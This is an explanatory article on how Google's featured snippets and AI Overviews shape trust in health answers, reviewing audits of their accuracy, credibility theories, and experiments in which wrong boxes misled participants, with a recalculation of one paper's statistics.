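# Search answer boxes as perceived authorities and the risk of harmful health advice

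## What answer boxes are and why health questions are a special case

Search engines answer many questions directly in an answer box, a panel above or beside the ranked list of links that makes up the ordinary results. Google has two main kinds. A featured snippet is a passage that Google copies from one web page, with a link to it. An AI Overview is new text that Google's language model, Gemini, generates for the query, usually with links to several pages.

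A parent who asks Google whether to call a doctor after a child has bumped their head will probably see an AI Overview first. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports that these overviews average about 280 words on health questions. On a desktop screen, up to three of the overview's sources appear to the right, with a button that lists the rest. On a phone, all the sources may be hidden until the reader taps "Show more", as screenshots in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) illustrate. A featured snippet sometimes appears below the overview, with perhaps three sentences from a hospital's advice page. The parent may therefore read two answers, produced by different processes, before reaching the ordinary search results.

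### How Google makes each box

A featured snippet is a box containing a short passage copied from a web page, with a link to that page. Google finds and ranks pages for a query as usual, then shows a snippet if its systems predict that a passage from one of them will answer the query. Google describes its selection criteria only loosely, as how well the passage answers the question and how helpful it is. A results page usually has one such box, though snippets also appear in the "People also ask" list of related questions.

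A snippet quotes a web page word for word, so a reader can check it against its source with one click. It can still mislead if the page is wrong or if the snippet leaves out important context. For example, a hospital page might describe how to watch a child at home after a mild bump, then add in the next paragraph that babies need a doctor's assessment. A snippet of the first paragraph would match the page exactly but would be bad advice for the parent of a baby. This is an error of omission, in which the answer lacks something the reader needs, such as a warning sign or an exception.

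An AI Overview takes more steps. Engineers call the general method retrieval-augmented generation, which means that software first fetches documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, describe Google's version as a custom Gemini model that works alongside the company's ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts. In outline:

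1. Google decides whether the query should get an overview at all.
2. Its systems retrieve pages that bear on the query.
3. Gemini receives material from those pages and composes a new text.
4. Google attaches links to the pages as the evidence for that text.

Google has published only generalities about the first step, deciding whether to show an overview. It says it shows one where it expects the overview to add something and has high confidence in the quality, and holds back on topics it considers sensitive, explicit, fast-changing or dangerous. Showing only the ordinary results, with no answer box, is called withholding. The thresholds are secret, so outsiders have to infer them by submitting queries and counting how often an overview appears. Xu and colleagues tested 55,393 trending US searches this way in March and April 2026. Queries phrased as questions drew an overview 64.7% of the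 time, compared with 9.5% for other queries. Trending searches are not typical, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a worried parent who types a full question is much more likely to get an AI answer than one who types three keywords.

Google describes overviews as backed by "top web results", yet Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. Studies disagree on whether this makes the sources worse. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, sorted sources into broad credibility classes and found that AI answers relied more on low-credibility sites than traditional search did. Xu and colleagues gave each domain a numerical score and found the reverse. They plausibly attribute the difference to their finer measure, but the two teams also used different queries. Aral's data come from 2024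 and 2025, and Google may have changed the system between the two studies.

The third step has no counterpart in a snippet. An overview, like a snippet, can drop an exception, but because Gemini writes new sentences, the overview can also reverse a finding, blend advice meant for different patients, or add something that no source contains. A statement is called grounded if the page cited for it supports it. Xu and colleagues split their overviews into 98,020 single claims and checked each one. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and another 7.0% had no match in the source text. The 7.0% figure is less certain because the crawler could not retrieve every page in full, and some of the missing support may have been in the text it missed.

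The bumped head is a real example. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues asked Google a parent's question of this kind, and the overview included advice to keep the child awake. None of the cited pages contained that advice. A parent who read them all would have found nothing contradicting it and could easily have missed that it wasn't there. An answer can also reverse a study's finding. Aral and colleagues describe a Google AI answer that attributed higher risks of infection and haemorrhage to women who had had an abortion, when the study behind it had found those risks in women who had decided against one.

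However, even a fully grounded sentence is false if its source is false, and an ungrounded one may still be good medical advice. The longer process can also reduce some risks. An overview built from five pages might include the exception about babies that a snippet from one page would cut.

### From snippets to overviews

Featured snippets date from 2014, if the marketing site Shno (2026) is right. Google first launched its AI summaries in May 2023, according to Digiday's *Google's AI Overviews reach over 2 billion monthly users*, and released them widely in the United States in May 2024. In October 2024 the trade outlet Search Engine Land reported that they had expanded to more than 100 countries and a billion monthly users. By May 2025 it was reporting over 200 countries and territories and 1.5 billion users, and two months later Google put the number of users at 2 billion. The latest official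 figure, from Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, is more than 2.5 billion people a month as of May 2026. Akintaro's (2026) *Google says AI Overviews has hit 2 billion users globally* reports that a Google vice president still gave the number of countries as "over 200" in a March 2026 briefing.

These are Google's own counts of people who use a search page with an overview on it, whether or not they read or believe the overview. People don't have to choose to see an overview, as they do to open a chatbot. Aral and colleagues provide independent evidence on the geographic spread. They ran the same 12,000 queries from 243 countries and territories in 2024 and again in 2025, and saw overviews in 7 of them the first year and 229 the next. France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba got none. Because the queries were identical, the growth must have come from Google and not from a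 change in how people search. The increase was especially large for Covid queries, with AI answers appearing on 1% of them in 2024 and 66% in 2025.

Featured snippets have become rarer. In *Goodbye, Featured Snippets*, a study for the search-marketing software company Ahrefs, Law (2025) examined a million US desktop result pages. Between January and June 2025, the share with a featured snippet fell from 15.41% to 5.53%, while the share with an AI Overview rose from 3.93% to 27.43%. Law thinks AI Overviews have replaced featured snippets. The timing fits, but a correlation over six months does not prove it. Google has not retired snippets, however. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) found both features together on 22% of the pages they collected for questions about pregnancy and baby care.

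The format of the overview keeps changing. Kerns (2026) reported in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* that in August 2026 some overviews began to open fully expanded on desktop, with a box labelled "Ask anything" that leads into AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Schwartz (2026) pointed out in *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries* that the longer text pushes the ordinary results further down. A month earlier, in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) had described overviews and AI Mode as "one seamless Search experience". A study of how people treated a short box with links beside it in 2024 may therefore not apply to an answer that fills the screen and takes follow-up questions.

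### "Your Money or Your Life"

Google has treated health as a special case since long before it had AI summaries. It employs people, known as search quality raters, to grade results by a published rulebook. Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2019) had a section on "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) pages, which were then defined by a list of subjects that included news, finance, shopping and health. In July 2022 Google redefined YMYL around harm, to cover topics that "require a high level of accuracy to prevent significant harm", according to the change log reprinted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Search Quality Raters Guidelines On July 28th* (2022). This definition clearly covers advice on a child's head injury.

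The guidelines' requirements for such pages mostly concern who is responsible for them. According to Search Engine Land's (2022) summary of the revision, expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness matter more than any other factor for topics with the most potential for harm. Google's example of a highly rated site is a health site produced by a medical institution, with content from doctors.

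The guidelines describe what Google is aiming for, not a rule that every health result has to pass. Raters compare versions of Google's results and help the company judge whether its systems work as intended, but their grades do not move individual pages up or down. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Google's John Mueller repeated that the guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking".

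Google's guidelines for search quality raters also fit snippets better than AI Overviews. A hospital's doctors write the text that appears in a snippet from its page, but Gemini writes the sentences in an overview, even when doctors wrote every page it links to. Google added AI Overview examples to the guidelines in a September 2025 update that it called minor, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*. Google also has a policy that snippets on medical topics should not contradict well-established or expert consensus. On its help page for overviews, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google warns users that "AI responses may include mistakes".

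### Why health is different

Someone who gets the wrong opening hours from an answer box finds out on reaching the shop. People rarely discover errors in health answers so quickly, and they look up health questions because they lack the knowledge to judge the answers. Many do not ask a professional. In a 2024 survey of pregnant women that Hu and colleagues cite, 85% had used Google to find information about their pregnancy. Over 80% said that what they found online had a medium to very high influence on their decisions, but only 42% reported checking it with their doctors.

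A small error in a health answer can also cause physical harm. Hu and colleagues give the case of a pregnant woman who asks whether a medicine is safe, where the answer can depend on a single word. Agnoli and colleagues took their questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published with marking schemes by physicians. Under one scheme, a response loses eight points if it recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. Most errors are much less dangerous, and many would lead to nothing worse than a needless appointment, so an error rate does not measure how often readers are injured.

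The right answer to a health question also depends on who is asking. Age, pregnancy, other medicines and earlier illness can all change it, and a search query seldom mentions them. A doctor would ask about them, but an answer box normally gives its answer at once to everyone who types the same words. The right answer also depends on where the person is, since emergency numbers, drug names and the law differ between countries. Zha and Chang (2026), in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, collected 1,920 responses to health queries from 12 countries and found that the language of the query strongly affected whether an overview drew on local sources. In South Korea, 2.7% of citations were local when the query was in English and 36.4% when it was in Korean. For English queries from Nigeria, the share was 0.2%.

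According to Zha and Chang, Google receives over a billion health searches a day. If every search produced an answer box and one box in ten thousand contained a dangerous error, Google would show about 100,000 dangerous errors a day.

### Trust, accuracy and safeguards

An answer box can hurt someone only if the answer is wrong or incomplete and the reader accepts it and acts on it. Evidence about one of these conditions is of little use in judging the others, so each is a separate question.

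The worry about answer boxes is perceived authority, a reader's willingness to accept an answer, without checking it, because of where it appears or who seems to give it. Researchers often measure something narrower, a credibility judgement, which is a reader's rating of how believable a piece of information is, whether or not it is true. In some experiments, participants also give a final answer about a treatment. Researchers count an answer that contradicts the medical evidence as a harmful decision, although no participant is actually harmed.

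Researchers mainly use audits to check whether answer boxes are right. They send a fixed set of queries to a search engine and grade the results. An audit can measure grounding, medical accuracy or errors of omission, and a box may do well on one and badly on another. An audit cannot show what readers do after seeing the box.

Google could reduce the harm by adding a referral cue, wording that directs the reader to a professional or an emergency service. It could also limit which sources an overview draws on, or withhold the box altogether. But withholding the box removes good answers along with bad ones and sends the reader back to ordinary results, where, as Hu and colleagues note, even top-ranked pages can contain false health claims.

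## Why readers might treat the top answer as an authority

Most people cannot test medical claims themselves, so most of what they know about medicine comes from others. In 1983 the library scholar Patrick Wilson used the term cognitive authority for the influence people have when others accept what they say because they seem competent and trustworthy. Rieh (2010), in *Credibility and Cognitive Authority of Information*, explains that this authority is limited to particular subjects, so a cardiologist may have it on heart disease but not on tax. It also depends on recognition, so an expert whom nobody recognises has none. A source can therefore have cognitive authority without being right.

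Wilson thought that people who cannot check a text against their own knowledge judge it by who wrote it, who published it, what type of text it is, and whether a few sentences sound plausible. Authority can also pass from one source to another, so a patient who trusts a doctor has some reason to trust a website the doctor recommends. A snippet from a hospital's page benefits in both ways, because it carries the hospital's name and Google's choice of the passage looks like a recommendation. Rieh suggests that even advertisements could benefit from appearing on Google, since most people treated its sponsored links like any other result, not knowing that advertisers paid for them.

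### Noticing, shortcuts and first impressions

A feature of a page can affect the page's credibility only if the reader notices it. In *Prominence-Interpretation Theory* (2003), Fogg models a feature's effect on credibility as the chance that a reader notices it multiplied by the value the reader gives it. Fogg used this to explain two studies from 2002 that seemed to conflict. In one, people interviewed by telephone said that a privacy policy mattered a great deal to a website's credibility, but in the other, people judged real websites and the policies had almost no effect because hardly anyone noticed them. Similarly, people might tell a pollster that an "AI" label on an answer box makes them wary, then miss the label when they search.

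Fogg also expected people with an urgent need to notice more. In a 1999 experiment, typing errors hurt a page's credibility more when the reader's need for the information was more critical. A frightened parent may therefore read an answer box more closely than a student in a laboratory does. The parent's interpretation is harder to predict. Kattenbeck and Elsweiler (2019), in *Understanding credibility judgements for web search snippets*, asked 105 people to judge search listings on three controversial topics. The participants' impressions often differed from those of assessors who had fact-checked the sources. Nine more people did the task while thinking aloud, and they often drew different conclusions from the same cue.

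Many of these judgements rely on mental shortcuts, which psychologists call heuristics. In *The MAIN Model*, Sundar (2008) argues that features of digital media act as cues that trigger these shortcuts. For example, a long message can seem strong before anyone has read it. Sundar also lists the relevance ranking of search results among the cues to credibility. The shortcut most relevant to AI Overviews is the machine heuristic. Sundar originally described it as the assumption that a story chosen by a machine must be objective and free from ideological bias (quoted in Waddell, 2026, *The effects of AI attribution, source priming and story topic*). *Machine heuristic*, an article that develops a scale to measure the belief, treats it more broadly as an assumption that machines perform better than people.

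The shortcut affects some people more than others. In an experiment by Sundar and colleagues, 160 people making airline reservations were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one. People who already believed strongly that machines are secure were more likely to disclose to the machine than people who believed it less, while the two groups treated the human agent alike. Giving out a card number is very different from accepting medical advice, but the result suggests that an AI label could raise some readers' trust and have no effect on others.

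The top answer could also influence readers through anchoring, the tendency for the first information a person sees to pull later judgements towards it. Anchoring does not require trust in the source. In the classic demonstration, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people who saw a wheel of fortune stop at a high number gave higher estimates of an unrelated quantity than people who saw it stop at a low one. If anchoring also affects how people judge health answers, a reader could dismiss an answer box and still end up closer to its advice.

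### What happened when researchers rearranged the results

Before answer boxes, the nearest equivalent was the first link. The best-known study of its influence, *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007), tracked students' eye movements as they searched. There were 22 undergraduates, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell U. Study Reveals Students' Trust in Google* (2007), and each had ten questions to answer. One group saw Google's real order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole list reversed. The students favoured links near the top even when the descriptions there were less relevant. Those with reversed lists seemed to sense a problem, spending an average of 10.9 seconds on the descriptions, compared with 6.5 seconds for the normal order, but they were still less successful at the tasks.

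*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) gives click counts for what appears to be the same experiment. Separate judges had rated the relevance of each result. The counts below combine the normal and swapped groups and cover only pages where a student clicked exactly one of the top two links.

| Judges' rating | Clicks on first link | Clicks on second link |
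|---|---|---|
| First link more relevant | 34 | 2 |
| Both equally relevant | 20 | 4 |
| Second link more relevant | 15 | 9 |

Students looked at the two links about equally often, so they didn't prefer the first simply because they missed the second. Relevance clearly mattered too, since they chose the second link much more often when it was more relevant. The numbers are small and come from a few students, and the questions were easy, such as where to find the tallest mountain in New York. Clicking the top link also takes only a few seconds and usually leads to a useful page, so a click is weak evidence that anyone would believe what the page said.

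The effect may have weakened since. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment in 2016 with 25 students in Germany and reported the results in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*. A result's position again influenced where the students looked more than its relevance did, but relevance had far more influence on what they clicked. When the results were shown in reverse order, about half of the students clicked Google's original top result at the bottom. But most of them were studying library and information subjects and had probably learned more about searching than the average person.

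The most useful early study of health decisions is *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions* (Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues, 2017). The researchers asked 60 students whether each of ten treatments helps, does not help or has inconclusive evidence. They took the correct answers from Cochrane reviews, which pool the clinical evidence. Each student judged two treatments without search results. For each of the other eight, the student saw a page of ten results, with either eight correct and two incorrect or the reverse. The researchers also varied whether the first correct result ranked first or third. "Inconclusive" was always a wrong answer, but it did not count as harmful.

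| What students saw | First correct result | Correct decisions | Harmful decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly incorrect results | Third | 23% | 41% |
| Mostly incorrect results | Top | 23% | 35% |
| No results | None | 43% | 20% |
| Mostly correct results | Third | 59% | 13% |
| Mostly correct results | Top | 70% | 6% |

Students answered less accurately after seeing misleading results than with no results. On whether cinnamon helps diabetes (it doesn't, according to the review), half of the students were right without searching, and none were after seeing mostly incorrect results. Students who said they knew a treatment well did a little better, with 34% correct on misleading pages compared with 20% of the others.

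The study is much less conclusive about position. Moving a correct result from third place to the top had no statistically significant effect on correct decisions (p = 0.16) and narrowly missed significance for harmful ones (p = 0.06). On mostly incorrect pages, accuracy stayed at 23%. If people anchored strongly on the first result, a correct one at the top should have helped more. However, a search result gives only a title and a couple of sentences, which may not answer the question, while an answer box usually states a conclusion. The study does firmly establish that the balance of correct and incorrect results on a page can mislead people, even without an answer box.

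### "One True Answer"

Featured snippets gave one result a much more prominent place than the top of a list. In March 2017, in Search Engine Land's *Google's "One True Answer" problem*, the search journalist Danny Sullivan criticised Google for presenting one of ten listings as if it were the very best answer, when it is sometimes badly wrong. One snippet stated that Barack Obama was planning a coup, while an ABC News story debunking the rumour appeared further down the page. Google's voice assistant, Google Home, read the same claim aloud without any other results. After Search Engine Land reported in 2014 that a snippet had called Obama king of the United States, Google started using that report as its source for the claim.

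Google replied that snippets are automatic matches to queries, that their content comes from other sites, and that it quickly removes snippets that violate its policies when someone alerts it. Sullivan doubted that complaints would catch enough errors, because someone who searches for whether Obama is planning a coup may be pleased to read that he is and not complain. Google also didn't address how snippets are presented. Readers see a highlighted answer and can't tell from its position that it is a guess made by software.

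Sullivan defended snippets better than Google did, arguing that they are useful, particularly when spoken. Standing at an open fridge, Sullivan once asked Google Home whether a guinea pig could eat grapes and got an immediate answer. Amazon's rival device relied more on databases and vetted sources, and could answer fewer questions. By Sullivan's figures, Google was showing hundreds of millions of snippets a day, too many to vet by hand. Sullivan therefore suggested dropping snippets from typed searches, where people can compare ten results, and having the voice assistant introduce its answers as a "best guess". All of this is based on how the box looks and sounds, as Sullivan had no measurements of what readers believed.

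### Does an AI Overview inherit this authority?

AI Overviews probably inherit some of the trust that readers placed in featured snippets. Hu and colleagues cite earlier research in which snippets attracted attention and could lead people to overestimate how trustworthy the information was. AI Overviews appear in the same place on the page and come from the same company. Anyone who learned over a decade that the top panel is usually right has no obvious reason to trust it less just because Gemini now writes the text. In *Invisible prescribers*, an opinion piece on a BMJ blog, van Kolfschooten and Gross argue that AI summaries have turned search engines into "voices of authority", replacing a range of sources that patients could compare with one confident answer. They add that an overview can make unproven claims more believable by mixing them with sound advice, and cite one that gave instructions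 for cleaning teeth with coconut oil alongside legitimate dental advice.

Links to respected sites should also make the answer seem authoritative, but that authority is questionable. In Wilson's account, a stranger gains authority when someone trusted vouches for them. When Gemini writes a sentence and Google links it to a hospital's page, the hospital has not vouched for the sentence and may never have seen it. A reader who takes the link as an endorsement mistakenly extends their trust in the hospital to the overview.

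Readers may instead distrust an overview because it is labelled as AI-generated, and many people have heard that AI makes things up. Appearing at the top of the page may not be enough to overcome that doubt. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found some evidence that placing a summary at the top made it more persuasive, but only among people with high trust in AI and only when the summary stressed benefits. Overviews were also criticised for misleading health advice soon after their American launch in 2024, which could make readers more doubtful. An overview also seems to fail two of Wilson's tests, author and publisher, because it is written by AI and has no single publisher behind it.

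That last objection is weaker than it looks because, as Rieh points out, people trust dictionaries and encyclopedias as a type of text, without knowing who compiled them. An unsigned overview in a neutral tone reads a lot like an encyclopedia entry. The argument from bad publicity also has a problem, because snippets had years of embarrassing headlines too. If people kept trusting snippets despite those headlines, it is unclear why similar ones would make them distrust overviews. The label is the more serious objection, if people notice it.

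### What each view predicts

The fairest test would show people the same text as a featured snippet, as an AI Overview and as an ordinary result. The text should be identical because real overviews are usually much longer than snippets, and length alone can make a text seem stronger. In this test, the two views lead to different predictions about three things researchers can measure.

| Measure | If overviews inherit the authority of snippets | If they do not |
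|---|---|---|
| Credibility ratings | Readers rate the text about equally in both boxes, and higher than in an ordinary result | Readers rate the text lower in the overview than in the snippet |
| Changed answers | A wrong overview shifts final answers as far as a wrong snippet, and further than an ordinary result | A wrong overview shifts answers less than a wrong snippet |
| Checking | Readers check both boxes equally rarely | Readers check overviews more often |

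Lower ratings for the overview would be evidence against inheritance. Equal ratings would be evidence against the sceptics, but only if participants had noticed the AI label. If they missed it, the experiment would provide little evidence about whether AI puts people off, although it would suggest that the label offers little protection in practice.

Pogacar and colleagues showed that ordinary search results can push people into wrong decisions, so a wrong overview that changes readers' answers is not, by itself, evidence that they treat it as a special authority. It would have to change more answers than the same claim does lower on the page. If it did not, that would count against the inheritance view, however harmful the overview was. If a wrong overview shifted answers as far as a wrong snippet did, the sceptics would have to explain why. Anchoring would be one possible explanation, especially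 if the same readers rated the overview as unreliable.

Checking is the hardest of the three to interpret. A reader who opens no links may trust the answer, or may have dismissed it and left. Overviews also have more links than snippets, which gives readers more chances to click. If both had the same number of links, more checking of overviews would count against inheritance, and equally rare checking would count against the idea that AI makes people cautious. Checking also may not be what protects people. In Pogacar's study, students averaged 3.73 clicks when they decided correctly and 3.02 when they made a harmful decision, but this may be because careful students both clicked more and decided better.

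People might also rate overviews poorly but still follow them without checking. In that case, their behaviour should count for more than their ratings, because perceived authority is about what readers accept, whatever they say about AI in general.

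## Experiments on whether people believe the box

In *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users’ Credibility Judgements*, Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022) showed people deliberately wrong featured snippets about medical treatments and counted how many people followed them. Four years later, two of the same researchers and their colleagues did the same with an AI Overview. In both experiments, a wrong box led many people to a wrong answer. It is much harder to tell from these experiments whether AI Overviews influence people more or less than snippets do.

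### A wrong featured snippet

The 96 participants were UK adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies. Each answered four questions: whether antioxidants help female subfertility, whether sealants prevent decay in permanent teeth, whether melatonin helps with jet lag, and whether traction (pulling on the spine) helps low back pain. According to the Cochrane reviews, sealants and melatonin work and the other two do not. The researchers chose these four questions from a list of ten because most people in a small pilot were unsure of the answers, so the experiment tests how snippets affect people who mostly have no firm view.

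Participants answered each question, looked at a page of results, and answered again. Over the four questions, each person saw four kinds of page:

- ten ordinary results and no snippet
- a correct snippet above nine ordinary results
- an incorrect snippet above nine ordinary results
- a snippet that contradicted the participant's first answer, whether that answer was right or wrong

Every page had five correct and five incorrect items, counting the snippet, so the balance stayed the same when the claim in the box changed. This is an important improvement on the experiment by Pogacar and colleagues, in which the pages that misled people had mostly incorrect items.

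Participants also rated each item's credibility on an 11-point scale. On average they gave the snippets 7.8 and the top ordinary result 6.49, a statistically significant gap (p = 0.021). Some of that gap may be due to the snippets answering the question more directly, rather than to the box. Four judges had helped to pick the snippet texts by rating how well each one answered the question, while the text under the ordinary results came from software that summarised each page.

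The wrong snippets also scored higher than the right ones, at 8.53 compared with 6.83. There was only one correct and one incorrect text for each treatment, so a few well-written passages or respectable web addresses could account for the difference. The result therefore doesn't show that people find false medical claims more believable than true ones, but it also provides no evidence that readers sense something wrong with a false snippet.

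People's answers moved in the same direction as the snippets. Correct answers fell from 62.5% to 32.3% after a wrong snippet and rose from 60.4% to 75.0% after a right one. They also fell from 60.4% to 54.2% after a contrary snippet and from 69.8% to 65.6% with no snippet. The paper reports all four changes as statistically significant, but the last looks suspicious because it is a net change of only four people out of 96.

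### Redoing the statistics

The researchers used McNemar's test, which ignores everyone who gave the same answer twice. Suppose that b people switched from right to wrong and c people switched from wrong to right. If the page had no effect on accuracy, b and c should be about equal. The test measures how far apart they are:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The −1 is a correction for small samples. A result above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

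The published figures are enough to work out how many participants switched from right to wrong (b) and from wrong to right (c). With the wrong snippet, 60 of the 96 participants were right beforehand and 31 afterwards, so b is 29 more than c. The paper also reports an effect size, Cohen's g, of 0.39. Cohen's g is the share of switchers who went in the more common direction, minus one half, so about 89% of the switchers went from right to wrong. The only whole numbers that fit are 33 for b and 4 for c, a total of 37 switchers.

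With those numbers, the formula gives 28² / 37, or about 21.2. The paper reports 225.73, which is exactly what the formula gives for 330 and 40 switchers, as if 370 answers had changed when only 37 could have. The other three published values also match counting every participant ten times, probably because each page had ten items to rate. A data file with one row per rating would repeat the participant's answer ten times, and the test would count each copy as a separate person. The paper's analysis of how long people took has the same problem, with 3,840 observations from 96 people who did four tasks each.

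| Snippet | Right before | Right after | Switched to wrong | Switched to right | Published χ² | χ² counting each person once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 63 | 14 | 10 | 6.34 | 0.4 |
| Right | 58 | 72 | 10 | 24 | 56.83 | 5.0 |
| Wrong | 60 | 31 | 33 | 4 | 225.73 | 21.2 |
| Contrary | 58 | 52 | 29 | 23 | 6.69 | 0.5 |

The main finding is the fall after wrong snippets, and chance alone would produce a fall that large in far fewer than one in a thousand experiments. The benefit of right snippets is also statistically significant, but the evidence for it is weaker (p ≈ 0.03). The changes after contrary snippets and with no snippet are well within what chance would produce.

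However, contrary snippets did influence people's answers. They pushed people who were right towards the wrong answer and people who were wrong towards the right one, so the two effects nearly cancelled out in the accuracy figures. After seeing a contrary snippet, 52 of the 96 participants changed the answer they had given a minute or two earlier, compared with 24 who changed theirs after seeing only ordinary results.

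The recovered counts also suggest that, on these questions, people followed the box about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Of the 60 people who were right before seeing a wrong snippet, 33 (55%) switched, as did 24 (63%) of the 38 who were wrong before seeing a right one. Wrong snippets lowered accuracy by about 30 percentage points, while right ones raised it by only about 15, because more people started out right than wrong, leaving more to mislead than to correct.

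### Who followed the snippet, and how sure they were

Participants' average certainty on a seven-point scale rose from 3.36 to 4.89 after a wrong snippet and from 3.54 to 4.89 after a right one. Misled readers therefore feel as sure as correctly informed ones, so their own sense of certainty gives them no reason to check.

When the snippet was wrong, about 80% of participants who had been unsure at the start ended with a harmful decision, compared with 44% of those who had been confident. The paper also reports a significant difference between the two groups across all four kinds of page, but it is much smaller (46.4% and 40.3%), and this test also appears to count each person ten times. With each person counted once, the statistic drops from 11.2 to about 1.1, which is not significant.

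The snippet had almost no effect on how people judged the rest of the page. They correctly classified about a third of the items as credible or not, whichever snippet they saw. If anchoring occurred, it affected their conclusion about the treatment and not their view of the other sources.

The experiment differed from ordinary searching in two ways, which probably had opposite effects on how much the box influenced participants. They couldn't open any of the results, so they had no way to check the snippet against a full page. They also had to rate all ten items, which took about a minute and a half per results page, whereas many people who search at home read only the box.

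### A wrong AI Overview in a live search

*Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic setting. The researchers gave each of 261 participants one treatment to look up: antioxidants, melatonin or traction. Participants typed their own queries, got live web results, and could open any page. One group saw only links, and another saw links with an AI Overview above them. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the overview from the text of the search results. The researchers had instructed it to give the wrong answer whenever a participant sought a direct answer to the treatment question.

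A third group saw the same kind of overview and also had a chatbot, which the researchers called a copilot. It coached people in judging sources but refused to answer the medical question.

| | Links only (88 people) | Wrong overview (81 people) | Wrong overview and coaching chatbot (92 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |
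| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |

The paper gives an odds ratio of 0.26 for the wrong overview compared with links only (p < 0.001). This doesn't mean that people with the overview were right only a quarter as often, because odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. The odds were about 1.9 with links only and 0.76 with the overview, a ratio of about 0.39. The published ratio is lower because it compares people who looked up the same treatment and were similarly familiar with it.

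As with the snippets, the people who were misled did not realize it. Confidence did not differ significantly between the groups, although accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points.

The effect on people who read a false answer could be larger than these figures. Someone who typed a few keywords instead of the question may have got an overview without the planted error, but the researchers still counted them in the overview group. The researchers also didn't ask participants for an answer before the search, so nobody can tell how many gave up a correct belief because of the overview and how many had no belief to begin with.

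### When people ignored the overview

Across all three groups, 89.4% of participants were right about melatonin, but only 41.7% were right about antioxidants and 32.6% about traction. Melatonin is the only one of these treatments that works, so it is the only one for which the false overview's answer was "no".

Only about nine of the 85 people who looked up melatonin answered incorrectly. Two of the three groups had the false overview, so even if all nine errors came from them, the great majority of people in those groups rejected its answer or never saw it. One possible reason is that the links contradicted it. Search results that answered only "yes" were about twice as common as results that answered only "no", and they received 96.9% of the first clicks on results that took one side.

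For antioxidants and traction, the answer in the false overview was "yes", which matched most of the search results that gave a definite answer. An overview may therefore be most persuasive when it repeats the answer that the links already seem to support. This is tentative without a breakdown by both treatment and group, and some participants may already have known the answer for melatonin because it is a familiar remedy. Still, the pattern is a good reason not to treat 43.2% as a general rate at which people resist a wrong overview.

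### Opening pages and asking a coach

People who opened at least one result were right 62.0% of the time, compared with 40.0% for those who opened none. This comparison mixes the three groups together, so it doesn't show that checking protects people. Participants with links only were the most likely to open a page, and they were the only ones who didn't have a false overview. Carefulness may also explain part of the gap, as it may have in Pogacar's study. The share of people who opened a page fell from 85.2% to 64.2% when the overview appeared, which supports the narrower claim that fewer people open pages when an answer is already on the screen.

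The coaching chatbot was meant to make people check more, but fewer than half of the participants given it opened a search result. Nearly everyone in this group used the chatbot, for about three minutes on average, and most used it before they searched. Many just wanted the answer. One participant told it, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you".

The experiment leaves open whether the chatbot's coaching helped. The chatbot group was correct 52.2% of the time, nine points more than the group with the overview alone, but that difference could be due to chance. The chatbot group was also almost 14 points less accurate than the links-only group. The p-value for that gap was 0.043, which would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 but not the 0.0125 the researchers had set because they were testing four hypotheses. Bink and colleagues take the lack of a significant difference as a sign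 that the chatbot may have offset some of the harm from the overview. That reading is too generous, because missing a strict threshold is not evidence that the two groups were equally accurate.

### Is it the box or the claim?

The 2026 experiment had no group that saw the same false claim as an ordinary search result, so it can't separate the effect of the box from the effect of the claim. Three other experiments come closer to separating the two, but none tested whether people answered a question about a treatment correctly.

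In *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (2023), Bink, Schwarz and colleagues studied 182 people with no strong view on school uniforms, intellectual property rights, or whether obesity is a disease. For each topic, the same four sources always filled the top four places, two in favour and two against. The researchers changed which source appeared first, as the featured snippet, so the main difference between participants' results was which argument was in the box.

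On a seven-point scale, opinions moved 0.55 points in favour after a supportive snippet and 0.28 points against after an opposing one. The two groups differed by 0.70 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, which lets researchers compare results from different scales. Participants could open the pages, but only about 18% did, and just over half of the clicks went to the snippet. Those who spent longer on the task were no less influenced.

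The researchers also looked at the reasons people gave, though these are weaker evidence than the shift in opinions. Of 99 participants who had not already used the snippet's type of argument, such as an economic or a moral one, 32 added it after searching. Bink and colleagues compare this with a one-in-seven chance of a match, because they sorted arguments into seven types. That benchmark is too simple, since some types come to mind much more easily than others on a given topic. People could also have found the argument lower on the page.

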